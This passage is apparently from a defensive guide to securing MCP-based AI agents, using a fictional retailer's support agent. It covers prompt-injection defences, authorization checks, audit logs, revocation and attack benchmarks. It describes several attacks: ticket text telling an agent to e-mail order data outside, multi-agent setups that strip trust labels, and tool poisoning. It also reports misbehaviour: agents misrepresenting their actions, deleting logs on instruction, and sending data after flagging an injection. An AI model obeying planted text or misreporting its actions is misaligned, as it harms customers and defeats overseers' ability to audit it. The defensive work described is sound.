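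FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, is more flexible. It hides untrusted results in named variables, which the planning model can pass to tools without seeing their contents. If the planning model needs information from a hidden result, it can send a quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the customer reports damage. A yes or no leaves little room for planted instructions. But Zhou and Zhang caution that a one-word answer can still decide whether confidential data leaves the company, so the retailer shouldn't let a ticket's text determine whether data may be released.

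The first results for FIDES are now history, because they come from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, models from 2024. On the AgentDojo benchmark, a GPT-4o agent with no protection carried out 152 planted attacks, and FIDES with its policies allowed none. That zero leaves out attacks that only altered the text of an answer. Protection also had a high price, as the percentages of tasks completed without an attack show:

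| Simulated setting | No protection | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Many of the banking failures were unavoidable under the rules because some tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent. Switching to o1 raised the share of travel tasks FIDES completed from 41% to 68%, so some of the failures came from the previous model's difficulty in using variables.

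*The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) gives more recent figures. With a recent model, none of the selected older attacks worked, even without a defence. Of the newly generated attacks, 17.5% succeeded against the undefended agent. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, a filter that screens untrusted text before the agent reads it, allowed 7.5% of attacks and kept task completion at 90%. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor.

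On those numbers a busy support team would choose the filter, but a filter's success rate depends on the attacks used to test it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites research in which attackers got past twelve defences by adapting to each one, though most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. CaMeL limits new tool calls without having to recognise an attack, but *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is slower because its model has to write a whole program.

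Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons understate the value of strict controls because they test protected agents without human help against unprotected agents that, in practice, would need a person to approve each risky action. Their successor to FIDES, Prudentia, gives the planning model information about the labels and policies so that it can avoid blocked actions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without human help than FIDES did and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals.

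Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text once, instead of approving each action that follows from it. For an e-mail that lists ten jobs, the user gets one prompt instead of ten. But if Alice vouches for a ticket without noticing the planted line, the agent will treat that line as trusted.

### Where labels lose track

Dividing the work among several agents can strip the labels. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to e-mail the data to an outside address as well. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted. The coordinating agent then put its summary into a request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as an instruction from its user and sent the e-mail.

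Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data through separate channels. Across their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Even with separate CaMeLs, the Slack test shows that an attacker who understands the gap can use it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest with the strongest models. If the support agent hands work to the order checker, the retailer should keep the customer's words out of the instruction field.

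Labels can also miss information that an agent reveals through its choices. Suppose the agent's program sends Mallory one of two standard replies, depending on whether Erin still lives at the old address. Neither reply contains data from Erin's record, so both pass the check, but Mallory still learns whether Erin has moved. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that this leak occurs when labels track data but not branches that depend on it. Costa and colleagues accept this weakness in FIDES because blocking every action that depends on private data would stop most useful work.

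### Authorization drift and how to check for it

An agent can also go beyond its task without leaking anything to an outsider. The leading example in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is an assistant asked to find free meeting slots in a user's calendar. The assistant reads the calendar, searches related e-mails for background, infers a conflict and messages a colleague to reschedule. It has standing permission to use all these tools, but the user asked only for free slots, so it goes beyond what the user authorized, starting with the e-mail search.

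The September 2026 paper proposes a checker, RAC, that examines each call before it leaves the host. It starts from a grant *G*, which for the calendar task covers reading one calendar to find free slots and excludes contacting others. For each proposed call *e*, it also loads *B*, the authority that remains after the earlier step on which *e* depends. The call may go ahead only if this holds:

```
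Consistent(e) = LocalAllow(e) ∧ ValidOrigin(e)
              ∧ (first call: RootOK(e, G); later call: ValidLineage(e))
              ∧ NoMorePermissive(e, B)
```

The symbol ∧ means "and". In words:

- `LocalAllow`: the tool's ordinary access check permits the call.
- `ValidOrigin`: everything the call refers to comes from the grant or from the verified output of an accepted step.
- `RootOK` or `ValidLineage`: the first call fits the grant, and each later call continues from an accepted step in the same session.
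- `NoMorePermissive`: the call stays within *B* in its action, data, purpose, delegation and conditions.

Each accepted step either narrows *B* or leaves it unchanged. A blocked step leaves no record, so the agent can't use it to justify another step. The e-mail search fails because neither the grant nor the calendar's output covers those messages. On ticket 4821, a customer number could support a call to `read_customer` if it came from the ticket's structured data, but not if it appeared only in the complaint's text.

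Zhang and colleagues tested RAC on TraceBench, a set of 1,248 workflows they designed, 1,008 of which RAC should block. RAC missed none of these. The strongest simpler check, which combined a list of permitted tools with a record of the data already used, missed 509. Because the researchers derived the correct answers from the same conditions that RAC enforces, the results show only that the software follows its specification and that simpler checks don't fully cover it.

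A second, more informative test used 300 plans that a language model wrote without any information about RAC. The researchers kept the 898 decisions whose correct answer followed from explicit facts about the call. RAC blocked 207 of the 223 unauthorised calls it encountered, or 92.8%, while the strongest simpler check blocked 68.8%. Neither blocked a legitimate call in this set. Most of the unauthorised calls RAC missed referred to earlier notes whose origin the records didn't fully show.

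The team also ran RAC in front of a real MCP file server. It stopped nine unauthorised calls in 29 planned steps. Without it, the same plans caused five unsafe side effects. The check took less than 0.4 milliseconds in 99% of cases, but it kept its records in memory, and a production system would add delays.

RAC does not check whether the initial grant is too broad. If Carol's grant for gift tickets includes the recipient's full record, the checker will allow the agent to read Erin's address. RAC also limits only the calls that pass through the checker, so a local program can avoid it by opening files directly.

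Its third limit would affect the retailer at once, because the prototype requires all the verified inputs to a call to come from one earlier step. The support agent's draft combines a ticket, a customer record and an order, which come from three separate steps, so RAC would block it. The retailer could replace the three tools with one that returns all the data for a ticket, or wait for a version that can merge several sources safely, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

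### When many small reads reveal too much

Mallory could also spread her questions across several tickets, asking in one which depot handled the gift, in another which day the courier visits that area, and in a third whether a neighbour accepted the parcel. Carol might reasonably allow each answer, but together the answers could narrow Erin's new address to a few streets.

Reader labels don't detect this. If Alice and Mallory may both read each answer, the inheritance rule lets them both read the combination. RAC doesn't detect it either, because each ticket starts a new session with a new grant.

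The problem also affects agents that never see an individual record. Suppose a reporting agent may see only totals for groups of ten or more customers. It asks for the total refunds paid to 11 customers and gets $1,340, then asks about the same group without Erin and gets $1,120. Both groups are large enough, but subtracting one total from the other shows that Erin received $220. Adding random noise to totals can hide such differences, but that doesn't work for a support agent, which needs exact records.

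Surapani and colleagues list limits on aggregation among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. The retailer can partly limit aggregation by capping how many different customers' records the agent reads for each employee in a day. This limits bulk theft but doesn't stop an employee from asking three questions about Erin. The retailer can also keep a history of what each person has learned about others. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, GAAP, that keeps a history of disclosures across tasks.

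Even with a history, the retailer needs a rule for how much disclosure in total is too much, and nobody has a general one. The limit depends on what Mallory already knows, which the retailer can't see, and Mallory can open the next ticket from another account. For gift orders, the retailer can avoid this problem by telling buyers only whether the parcel arrived, however many tickets they open.

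## Recording who authorised each action

If Erin later tells the retailer that Mallory has found her new address, someone has to establish whether the support agent disclosed it. The database server and the e-mail server both allowed the calls, so a log of refusals would contain nothing about them. The retailer needs a record of every tool call, whether or not it went ahead, with enough detail to answer these questions:

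| Question | What to record | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The user, the ticket and the original request | The verified token and the host |
| Which agent acted? | The agent's identity and approved version | The token and the registry |
| Through which chain? | Every agent or service that passed the task on, in order | The token's nested `act` claims |
| Under which grant? | The token's identifier, issuer, audience, scopes and expiry time | The verified token |
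| Under which policy? | The rule, its version, the decision and any human approval | The enforcement point |
| With which arguments? | The tool, its fingerprint and the arguments | The MCP server |
| On what data? | The items the agent had read, with their trust labels | The host |
| With what result? | Whether the call took effect, and what it changed | The MCP server and the system behind it |

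Surapani and colleagues propose a similar set of fields. They add that links between data and the calls it influenced take the most resources to record and search.

The policy version matters because rules change. In Erin's case, it would show that the rule in force at the time allowed the reply, so the fault lay in the rule, not in the server's enforcement of it. Similarly, the fingerprint identifies the tool description in use at the time, even if it has since changed.

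Rerunning the agent later cannot fill in values missing from the record, because identical prompts can lead an agent to different actions, as the six-agency guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners points out.

### The record of one denied e-mail

Suppose Carol has approved routine replies. The support agent hands each one to a helper, the reply writer, which may use `send_email` only to write to the customer on the ticket. Someone has added a line to ticket 4821 telling the assistant to send the order history to a "claims desk" at an outside address. The reply writer tries to do so, and the e-mail server blocks the call. The full record could look like this:

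```
{"record": "mail-58213",
 "time": "2026-12-03T10:06:12Z",
 "trace": "7c1e5a90b3d24f6688a1c0de4b92f735",
 "user": "alice",
 "task": {"ticket": "4821", "request": "Answer this ticket"},
 "agent": {"id": "reply-writer", "approved_version": 6},
 "chain": ["support-agent", "reply-writer"],
 "grant": {"token_id": "t-90c2",
           "issuer": "https://login.retailer.example",
           "audience": "https://mail.retailer.example/mcp",
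           "scope": "mail:send", "expires": "10:11"},
 "call": {"tool": "send_email", "fingerprint": "(hash)",
          "to": "claims@outside.example",
          "body": "(encrypted, reference b-2291)"},
 "data_read": [{"item": "ticket 4821", "trust": "untrusted"},
               {"item": "order 66120", "trust": "trusted"}],
 "policy": {"rule": "reply-to-customer", "version": 14,
            "decision": "deny",
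            "failed": "recipient is not the customer on the ticket"},
 "approval": "none",
 "result": "blocked before sending",
 "previous_hash": "(hash of record mail-58212)"}
```

An investigator can reconstruct most of the event from this. Alice asked for an answer to ticket 4821. The support agent handed the reply to the reply writer, which tried to e-mail an address that doesn't belong to the customer. The token was valid and carried the right scope, so a scope check alone would have allowed the e-mail. Version 14 of the rule blocked the e-mail because of its recipient.

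The investigator can open the two items in `data_read` and find that address only in the ticket, in a sentence addressed to the assistant. This is strong evidence that someone planted the sentence, although the record doesn't directly show why the model chose the address. The encrypted body shows what the attacker would have received.

Surapani and colleagues trace a similar call, in which a meeting invitation asks a calendar assistant to e-mail salary details to an outsider. The enforcement point refuses the call without needing to detect that the text is malicious. The user then sees a readable explanation of the refusal and can contest the decision. Alice needs such an explanation too, because an honest customer may have written from a second address. She could then verify that address and have the customer's account updated.

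### What a missing field hides

If the record doesn't name the user, the investigator has only a ticket number and an agent. The ticket is assigned to Alice, but that doesn't show that she made the request. Bob might have opened the ticket, or a scheduled job might have started the agent. The six agencies describe a compromised procurement agent whose logs look legitimate because all its actions appear under a trusted agent's identity, which delays detection.

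Without the chain, the record would still include Alice and the reply writer, but not the agent that gave the reply writer its task. If several agents used the reply writer, security staff could not tell which one to investigate or suspend.

If the record omits the policy decision, a reader cannot tell why a call failed. A rule may have blocked it, or the mail system may have been down for a minute. If the mail system was down, the same message would go out on the next attempt, so the retailer would have a security gap that looks like a working control.

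Many companies seem to lack this information. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, which sells identity software. Only 28% of the organisations surveyed could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Surapani and colleagues infer that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments have no accountability. That overstates the finding, because an organisation that can trace actions in only nine of its ten systems is not counted in the 28%.

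### Joining logs from different systems

The record of the denied e-mail would be split across three components. The host, which runs the client, has Alice's request and the list of items the agents read. The gateway has the tool name and the time. The e-mail server has the verified token, the arguments and the decision. The mail system behind it has no record, because the call never reached it. For a permitted call, it would list only the account `mail-app`.

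Matching these entries by time is unreliable, since clocks differ and Alice's and Bob's agents may call the same server in the same second. The request number in an MCP message doesn't help either, because the specification only requires it to differ from the sender's other unanswered requests, so both agents can send a request numbered 7. The July 2026 revision removed the session identifier, so any log system that grouped calls by it needs another way to group them.

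A trace identifier solves this. The host creates a random value when Alice makes her request, and every later component copies it into its own log entries. In MCP the value travels in the message's metadata:

```
"_meta": {"traceparent":
  "00-7c1e5a90b3d24f6688a1c0de4b92f735-91d3e07ac45b2f68-01"}
```

The first two digits give the format's version. The next 32 identify the trace and stay the same throughout the task. The following 16 identify the step that made this call, so an investigator can link each operation to the one that started it. The last two are flags, and `01` means the caller may have recorded the trace.

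Some software already worked this way before the July revision documented the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. In *SEP-414*, the proposal behind the change, Cole (2025) argued that developers might otherwise choose different names for the same value, which would break traces. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's release-candidate post, the fixed names allow a trace to follow a call from the host through the client and server to whatever the server calls next.

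The specification doesn't require anyone to send a trace identifier. The 2.x versions of the official Python package pass it on automatically, according to Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, but older servers may need extra code. The retailer can check whether the identifier reaches every log by making one call and searching the logs for it. The identifier is most likely to be missing from the database log. The database server can fix this by adding the identifier as a comment to each query, if the database logs query text.

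Because the identifier is in the message body, it also works for local servers, which have no headers. A gateway that reads only headers won't detect it unless the client also copies it into a header.

Four details can still spoil the result:

- The client chooses the identifier, so a faulty or hostile one can reuse another task's value. The identifier groups entries, but the user's name must come from the verified token.
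- Tracing systems often keep only a sample of traces to save storage. The audit log has to keep every call.
- If the gateway deletes its entries after 30 days and the database after seven, nobody can join them in the second week.
- The `baggage` field can carry any names and values a developer adds, including a customer's number. The host should remove it before calling the outside parcel-tracking server.

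The parcel company also keeps its own logs, which the retailer can't search. Surapani and colleagues list joining logs across organisations as an unsolved problem. The retailer can at least record exactly what it sent and what it received.

### From MCP's logging feature to OpenTelemetry

MCP has a built-in logging feature that lets a server send log messages to the client, but the July revision deprecated it. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the earliest revision that could remove it is the first one released on or after 28 July 2027. Servers can and should still keep their own logs.

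The old logging feature was a poor basis for an audit because it sent the messages to the caller, whose actions an auditor might need to check. Under the July revision, the caller can also switch the messages off by omitting the log-level field from a request, because the server must not send any log messages for a request without it.

The project recommends two replacements. Local servers can write to their standard error stream, a text channel separate from the one that carries MCP messages, and structured records can go through OpenTelemetry, an open standard and set of tools for collecting traces, measurements and logs. On the engineer's laptop, the engineer's own software controls where the error stream goes, so the stream needs to be forwarded to a central log before it can serve as evidence.

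OpenTelemetry records each operation as a span, an entry with a start time, an end time and named attributes. Its conventions for AI give standard names to model calls, agent runs and tool calls. For ticket 4821, the spans would form this tree, with the model calls left out:

```
invoke_agent support-agent
├─ execute_tool read_ticket
├─ execute_tool read_order
└─ invoke_agent reply-writer
   └─ execute_tool send_email   (denied)
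```

OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP add attributes such as `mcp.method.name`. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, they arrived in version 1.39, and version 1.41 required each tool span's name to include the tool's name. These conventions and the agent conventions in *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* have since moved to a separate repository. The agent conventions still have "development" status, so names may change again.

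The retailer should therefore note which version each component uses and translate the attributes into its own fixed audit fields. It should also expect to add fields for the grant, the policy version and the decision, because the conventions are mainly for monitoring performance and fixing faults.

### Why the model's explanation is not evidence

If asked why it tried to e-mail the claims desk, the reply writer's model might answer that Alice had requested a copy for the insurer. That explanation could sound honest but simply repeat the planted text. Even if it were true, it would come from the component whose authority is in doubt, without any check on Alice's identity.

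The user, grant and approval fields must never contain values that the model wrote. If a refund needs Alice's confirmation, the `approval` field should refer to the entry that the confirmation page created when she clicked. Text generated by the model, such as "the user confirmed", should not count as approval.

The model's reasoning can still help an investigator find where a task went wrong. The six agencies warn that agents may misrepresent their actions, and recommend monitoring agents' internal reasoning, flagging differences between stated intentions and observed behaviour, and using independent systems to check agents' reports against system logs. The retailer can store the explanation in a separate field labelled as the model's own text.

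### Showing that nobody changed the log

An intruder who takes over an agent has a reason to erase the evidence, and an agent can also erase it by following a bad instruction. In one scenario described by the six agencies, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete them. At the retailer, the e-mail server writes the record through an account that no agent can use.

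Append-only storage allows new records but blocks changes and deletions. It protects the log from agents and ordinary staff, though an administrator of the storage system may be able to turn the restriction off.

A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short fingerprint, and each fingerprint in the chain also covers the one before it:

```
h(1) = H(record 1)
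h(n) = H(h(n−1), record n)
```

If someone edits record 58,213, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, or delete the newest records and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. The retailer can detect both by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to a system that the administrator can't change, such as an outside auditor's. The chain then proves that no records up to that point have been changed, removed or reordered, but not that they were true when written. Nor does it prove that every call was recorded, since a call that bypassed the e-mail server would leave no gap in the chain.

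With signed receipts, the e-mail server signs a summary of each call and its decision and returns it to the host. The signature proves that whoever held the server's private key made that statement. If the matching record later disappears from the server's log, the host's copy reveals the loss. Surapani and colleagues describe a protocol, Human Delegation Provenance, in which each agent signs its own hand-off. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session's identifier can check the whole chain of hand-offs offline.

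A signature can't show that a person wanted the action. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that a key signed something, which existing methods provide, from proof that a human intended the particular result, which remains an open problem. When Alice approved "Answer this ticket" and a model turned that into a call to `send_email`, no signature covered that step. In NIST's concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to tie actions back to human authorization. Hash chains and signatures largely answer the first question, but the second still requires a person to approve each important action.

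### Personal data and secrets in the log

A complete log of the support agent's work would contain thousands of customers' addresses and complaints, which makes it nearly as attractive to a thief as the customer database. It would also document Alice's working day minute by minute. The retailer can reduce the risk in three ways, each of which costs an investigator something:

| Method | What an investigator can still learn | Weakness |
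|---|---|---|
| Redaction before storage | Which tool ran, for whom and with what result | The removed text is gone for good, and filters miss personal details in free text |
| Keyed hashing | Whether two calls used the same value, or whether a call used a value the investigator already knows | It hides unknown values, such as an attacker's address |
| Encryption with restricted access | Everything, once someone approves access | Anyone who obtains the key can read everything |

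The hashing needs a secret key. With an ordinary hash, anyone who has a list of the retailer's 200,000 customers could hash every e-mail address in moments and look for matches.

The sample record combines these methods. The recipient is readable, because an unknown outside address is the investigator's best lead, but the message body is encrypted. The record includes the token's identifier but never the token itself, since anyone who read a live token in the log could use it. Passwords and API keys in arguments need to be redacted before the record is stored.

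Deleting personal data would break a hash chain that covers it. The retailer can avoid this by storing the body outside the log, encrypted with its own key, and putting only a reference and the hash of the encrypted text in the record. When the retention period ends, the retailer destroys the key and the body. The hash chain remains valid, and the record still shows that the agent tried to send something.

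The same arrangement helps to limit the volume of stored logs. The six agencies warn that agents' logs can become very large and repetitive, and recommend storage-efficient methods. The retailer could keep message bodies for a few months and the much smaller records of decisions for longer.

### Legal duties and official recommendations

The EU AI Act has the most specific logging rules, but they apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Surapani and colleagues explain that Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, and Article 19 requires providers to retain the logs. They note that writers on agent security often mistakenly cite Article 13 for these rules, though it concerns transparency towards the organisations that use a system. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires providers and user organisations to keep the logs they control for at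 least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

These duties don't apply yet. Most of the Act was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but according to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* says the delay is meant to ensure that technical standards and support are ready before enforcement begins.

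| Source | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses listed in Annex III | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Automatic event logs, which providers must retain |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI built into regulated products | Binding from 2 August 2028 | The same |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Binding now | A documented legal basis for using personal data, access for the people concerned and identification of breaches |
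| Six-agency guidance | Recommendation | Unified logs of exchanges between agents, readable records of tool use, and regular audits of changes to identities and privileges |
| NIST concept paper | Draft for discussion, with its formal comment period closed since April 2026 | No requirements |

The support agent is probably not high-risk, because refund recommendations for damaged goods aren't among the uses listed in Annex III. The agent that assigns tickets at night is harder to classify, because the list includes systems that allocate work according to employees' behaviour or personal traits. It should fall outside the list if it considers only urgency and the length of each queue, but it could be covered if it learned which employees calm angry customers best and assigned tickets accordingly. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, but never one that profiles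 people.

Even for high-risk systems, the Act prescribes results. It does not require hash chains or OpenTelemetry, although either could help a company show that it complies. If the retailer has customers in the EU, data protection law affects it sooner than the Act does. That law covers personal data in the logs, so a request from Erin for her data may extend to them.

These records don't settle who is legally responsible for what an agent did. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorization, but not whether anyone validly granted the authority behind it. The log would show that the reply writer held a valid token for sending e-mail under a rule that Carol approved, but not that she was entitled to approve it, so the retailer should also keep a record of the decision that gave her that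 power.

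## Testing the limits and withdrawing access

Even a complete log records only the calls that programs have made, so it can't show whether the database server would refuse a stolen token if nobody has tried one. Zhou and Zhang argue that an evaluation should examine the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as the agent's observed behaviour. The retailer therefore has to make forbidden calls on purpose and check that each one fails.

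### A test plan for the support agent

These tests use the agent's original four tools and a copy of the system filled with invented customers.

| Test | What the tester does | Expected result | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token for another service | Sends the e-mail server's token to the database server | 401 error | At once, in the reply |
| Tool outside the allowlist | Calls `issue_refund` with Alice's valid token | 403 error and no refund | At once, in the reply |
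| Another customer's record | Calls `read_customer` with a number that isn't on the ticket | Error or empty result | At once, in the reply |
| Altered tool description | Changes one word in the description of `draft_email` after the agent has connected | The host or gateway withholds the tool | In the host's or gateway's log |
| Planted text in a ticket | Adds a request for a second refund and a copy of the order history | No refund and no e-mail | Usually in the servers' logs |
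| Sub-agent asking for wider authority | Has the order checker request `customers:read` in a token exchange | The authorization server refuses | In its log or the issued token |
| Call around the gateway | Sends a valid `read_ticket` call straight to the ticket server | The server refuses the connection | At once to the tester, but in live use only in the logs |

For most of these tests, the tester should send requests directly to the server, not through the agent. If the tester asked the agent to call `issue_refund`, the model might decline, and the server's own check would remain untested. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training page from a maker of security-testing software, explains that an MCP server accepts requests from any client that can send them, and warns that leaving a tool off a user's list doesn't necessarily prevent that user from calling it.

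Each test of a forbidden call needs a matching call that is permitted, such as `read_customer` with the right number. Otherwise a server that is down would pass every test.

After the 403 error, the `issue_refund` test should continue with the tester requesting the missing scope, `refunds:issue`. The authorization server should refuse without showing Alice a consent screen. The planted ticket test also needs a person to read the draft reply, because the ticket's text can distort the reply without causing any forbidden call.

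The retailer should repeat the tests after every change that requires fresh approval. It should also run the direct calls against the live system, using a test customer, because the live settings may differ from the copy's.

### Detecting failures from logs

Some failures look like normal work. The order checker still returns the right delivery status even when the authorization server gives it too much access. A malicious server can also send a false reply. *COPEX*, a benchmark of attacks on MCP systems (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026), describes one that reports success while opening a connection that lets an attacker control the machine. Only the record of what had run revealed the attack.

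In live use, the retailer can have its log system raise an alert for any of these events:

- **A refused call to a tool outside the allowlist.** The support agent has no reason to try a fifth tool, so even one refusal deserves a look.
- **A call in a server's log with no matching gateway entry.** Someone has gone around the gateway.
- **A token arriving from a machine other than the host.** Someone may have stolen it.
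- **More customers' records read for an employee than that employee has tickets.** The agent may be collecting data.
- **A call that succeeds after the agent's suspension.** The suspension hasn't reached every server.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend rules or baselines of normal behaviour that can trigger an alert or pause an agent. An automatic pause suits the support agent because staff can write replies themselves for an hour. A baseline from a quiet November might cause false alarms in January, when customers are returning goods.

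None of these alerts would catch Mallory getting Erin's address, because every call in that attack was permitted. Carol could find such cases only by reading a sample of the replies to gift tickets.

### What the MCP benchmarks found

Published benchmarks mostly measure how often an attack succeeds against a model or product. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 2,000 attacks of 12 types against ten models from 2024 and 2025. They checked the workspace after each attack for effects such as changes to sensitive data. On average, 40.35% of attacks succeeded.

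The most effective attack used a tool that requested an argument it didn't need, and it worked 76.5% of the time. Against OpenAI's GPT-5, it succeeded in 98.75% of cases, while tool results disguised as user messages succeeded in only 0.33%. An average over attack types would hide that difference. At the retailer, the unneeded argument could be a customer's phone number requested by a parcel-tracking tool, and a reviewer should notice it when approving the tool's arguments.

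In *MCPSecBench*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Desktop with Opus 4.5, OpenAI with GPT-4.1, and the code editor Cursor. They tried 17 types of attack, 15 times each. Direct prompt injection never worked on Claude Desktop and always worked on Cursor. Attacks using tools that changed their behaviour after the platform had started treating them as trusted succeeded in 73.3% to 93.3% of attempts. Two attacks on the connection, one that intercepted messages and one that redirected traffic, worked every time on all three platforms. The researchers also tested two added defences against 11 of the attack types. On average, these stopped only 17.9% and 28.9% of attacks, although the second average includes zeros for two attack types that the defence doesn't cover.

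COPEX, from October 2026, keeps the agent software fixed and changes only the model. Across 25 attack types, nine models and 3,375 trials, the average success rate was 64.4%. These are the percentages for five of the models:

| Attack | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 types | 44.3 | 45.1 | 67.5 | 74.1 | 81.6 |
| Instructions planted in files | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
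| Descriptions that change the user's arguments | 0.0 | 20.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 93.3 |
| Redirected connection | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The choice of model greatly affects how often planted instructions succeed, but it doesn't affect redirected connections, which happen outside the model's input. In a smaller test of eight attacks, a second model scanned the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results. This cut the average attack success rate from 80.6% to 41.2%, but redirection still worked every time. The scanner read each tool's description only when the tool was registered, so it would not have checked later changes.

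The scoring method also affects the results. For the same six attack types, Birhan and colleagues measured a success rate of 76.7% using fixed checks on the recorded events and 83.3% using a language model to judge the outcome.

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (November 2026) tested 18 models in 12 agent frameworks against malicious text in tool descriptions, argument schemas and results. Attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time overall, but in only 8 of 530 cases (1.5%) with Claude Opus 4.8. That rate isn't directly comparable with the previous Opus version's 44.3% in COPEX, which includes attacks that no model could refuse. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to identify the text as a prompt injection and then send the data anyway, so testers have to check which calls the agent made, whatever the model wrote about them.

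Newer models are almost as vulnerable as older ones to some attacks. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) examined tools that web pages offer to agents. Two attacks that relied on a malicious tool being present succeeded 94% and 100% of the time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and always against two older models. Attacks that relied on a tool's wording succeeded between 0% and 78% of the time against the newer models.

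### Refusal rates and an attacker who keeps trying

In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 8.5% of about 19,600. Even the lower rate means about 60 successes. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

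```
1 − (1 − p)^n

p = 0.5%, n = 100:   39%
p = 0.5%, n = 500:   92%
```

An attacker who can open tickets freely can make 500 attempts. The retailer's real odds may be worse, because an attacker learns from failures and can reuse any wording that works.

A fixed test set contains only the attacks its designers chose, and a model's developer may have trained the model to resist published ones. Small samples also leave uncertainty. Prompt injection on Claude Desktop succeeded in none of 15 independent attempts, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18%. The six agencies also warn that minor changes in wording can affect the results of existing evaluations, and that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

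A deterministic block is ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same input. The check on `issue_refund` reads the tool name and the token's scopes but not the ticket, so a cleverly worded complaint can't change its decision. The tester doesn't need to repeat the same call hundreds of times. Any wrong answer is a bug that someone has to fix before the agent goes live.

Tests should cover every route that ought to end in a block. For the support agent, the tester should call all 14 unneeded tools, encode a tool name in Base64, add a copy recipient to an e-mail, and switch off the policy service to see whether calls stop.

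A blocking mechanism can also apply its rules correctly but lack a rule it needs. Ravindran and Deochake compared logical rules, a hand-written scoring program and a language model on 20 tool-use scenarios. With complete instructions, all three made every decision correctly. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed the rules on combining tools and on whether a tool behaved as declared.

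To test the model's refusals, the retailer should use many differently worded tickets, have someone revise the wording after each failure, and report both the success rate and the number of attempts. It should repeat the test for every new model version. The results show how often the blocks are likely to be needed, but they don't justify removing them.

### Withdrawing the support agent's access

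Suppose an alert shows that someone is using the support agent's token from an unknown machine. The retailer should act in this order:

1. **Suspend the agent.** The authorization server stops issuing tokens for it, and the gateway refuses its calls.
2. **Revoke its refresh tokens.** This covers every employee who has used the agent, since a thief may hold more than one token.
3. **Invalidate the access tokens or wait for them to expire.** A server that checks only a token's signature, audience and expiry time will keep accepting it. To end access sooner, the servers must ask the authorization server whether each token is still valid or check a list of cancelled ones.
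4. **Replace the downstream keys.** If the intruder may have read the key to `support-db`, cancelling Alice's token won't keep them out of the database. Every other program that uses the account needs the new key at the same time.
5. **Stop running tasks and queued work.** Staff should first save what the host holds in memory, because ending the process may erase it.
6. **Preserve the records.** Staff copy the logs from the host, gateway, servers and authorization server before routine deletion removes them, and keep the agent's registry entry.

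Afterwards, a tester sends a harmless call with an old token to each server, both directly and through the gateway, and records when the calls begin to be refused. The six agencies recommend testing incident procedures in advance. A rehearsal could reveal, for example, that nobody on the night shift can replace the database key.

Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that cancelling an MCP task is cooperative, so the work may continue even after the server confirms that it accepted or attempted the cancellation. Ending a process doesn't remove messages it has already queued, and revoking a token doesn't stop a job that no longer checks it.

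Suppose the reply writer scheduled an e-mail for 11:00 and the retailer suspended that agent at 10:30. The mail system has already accepted the e-mail and will send it at 11:00 unless it first checks the agent's status again. Zhu and Wang call a check that blocks such an action a fence, and they place it where the action would take effect, in this case the mail system.

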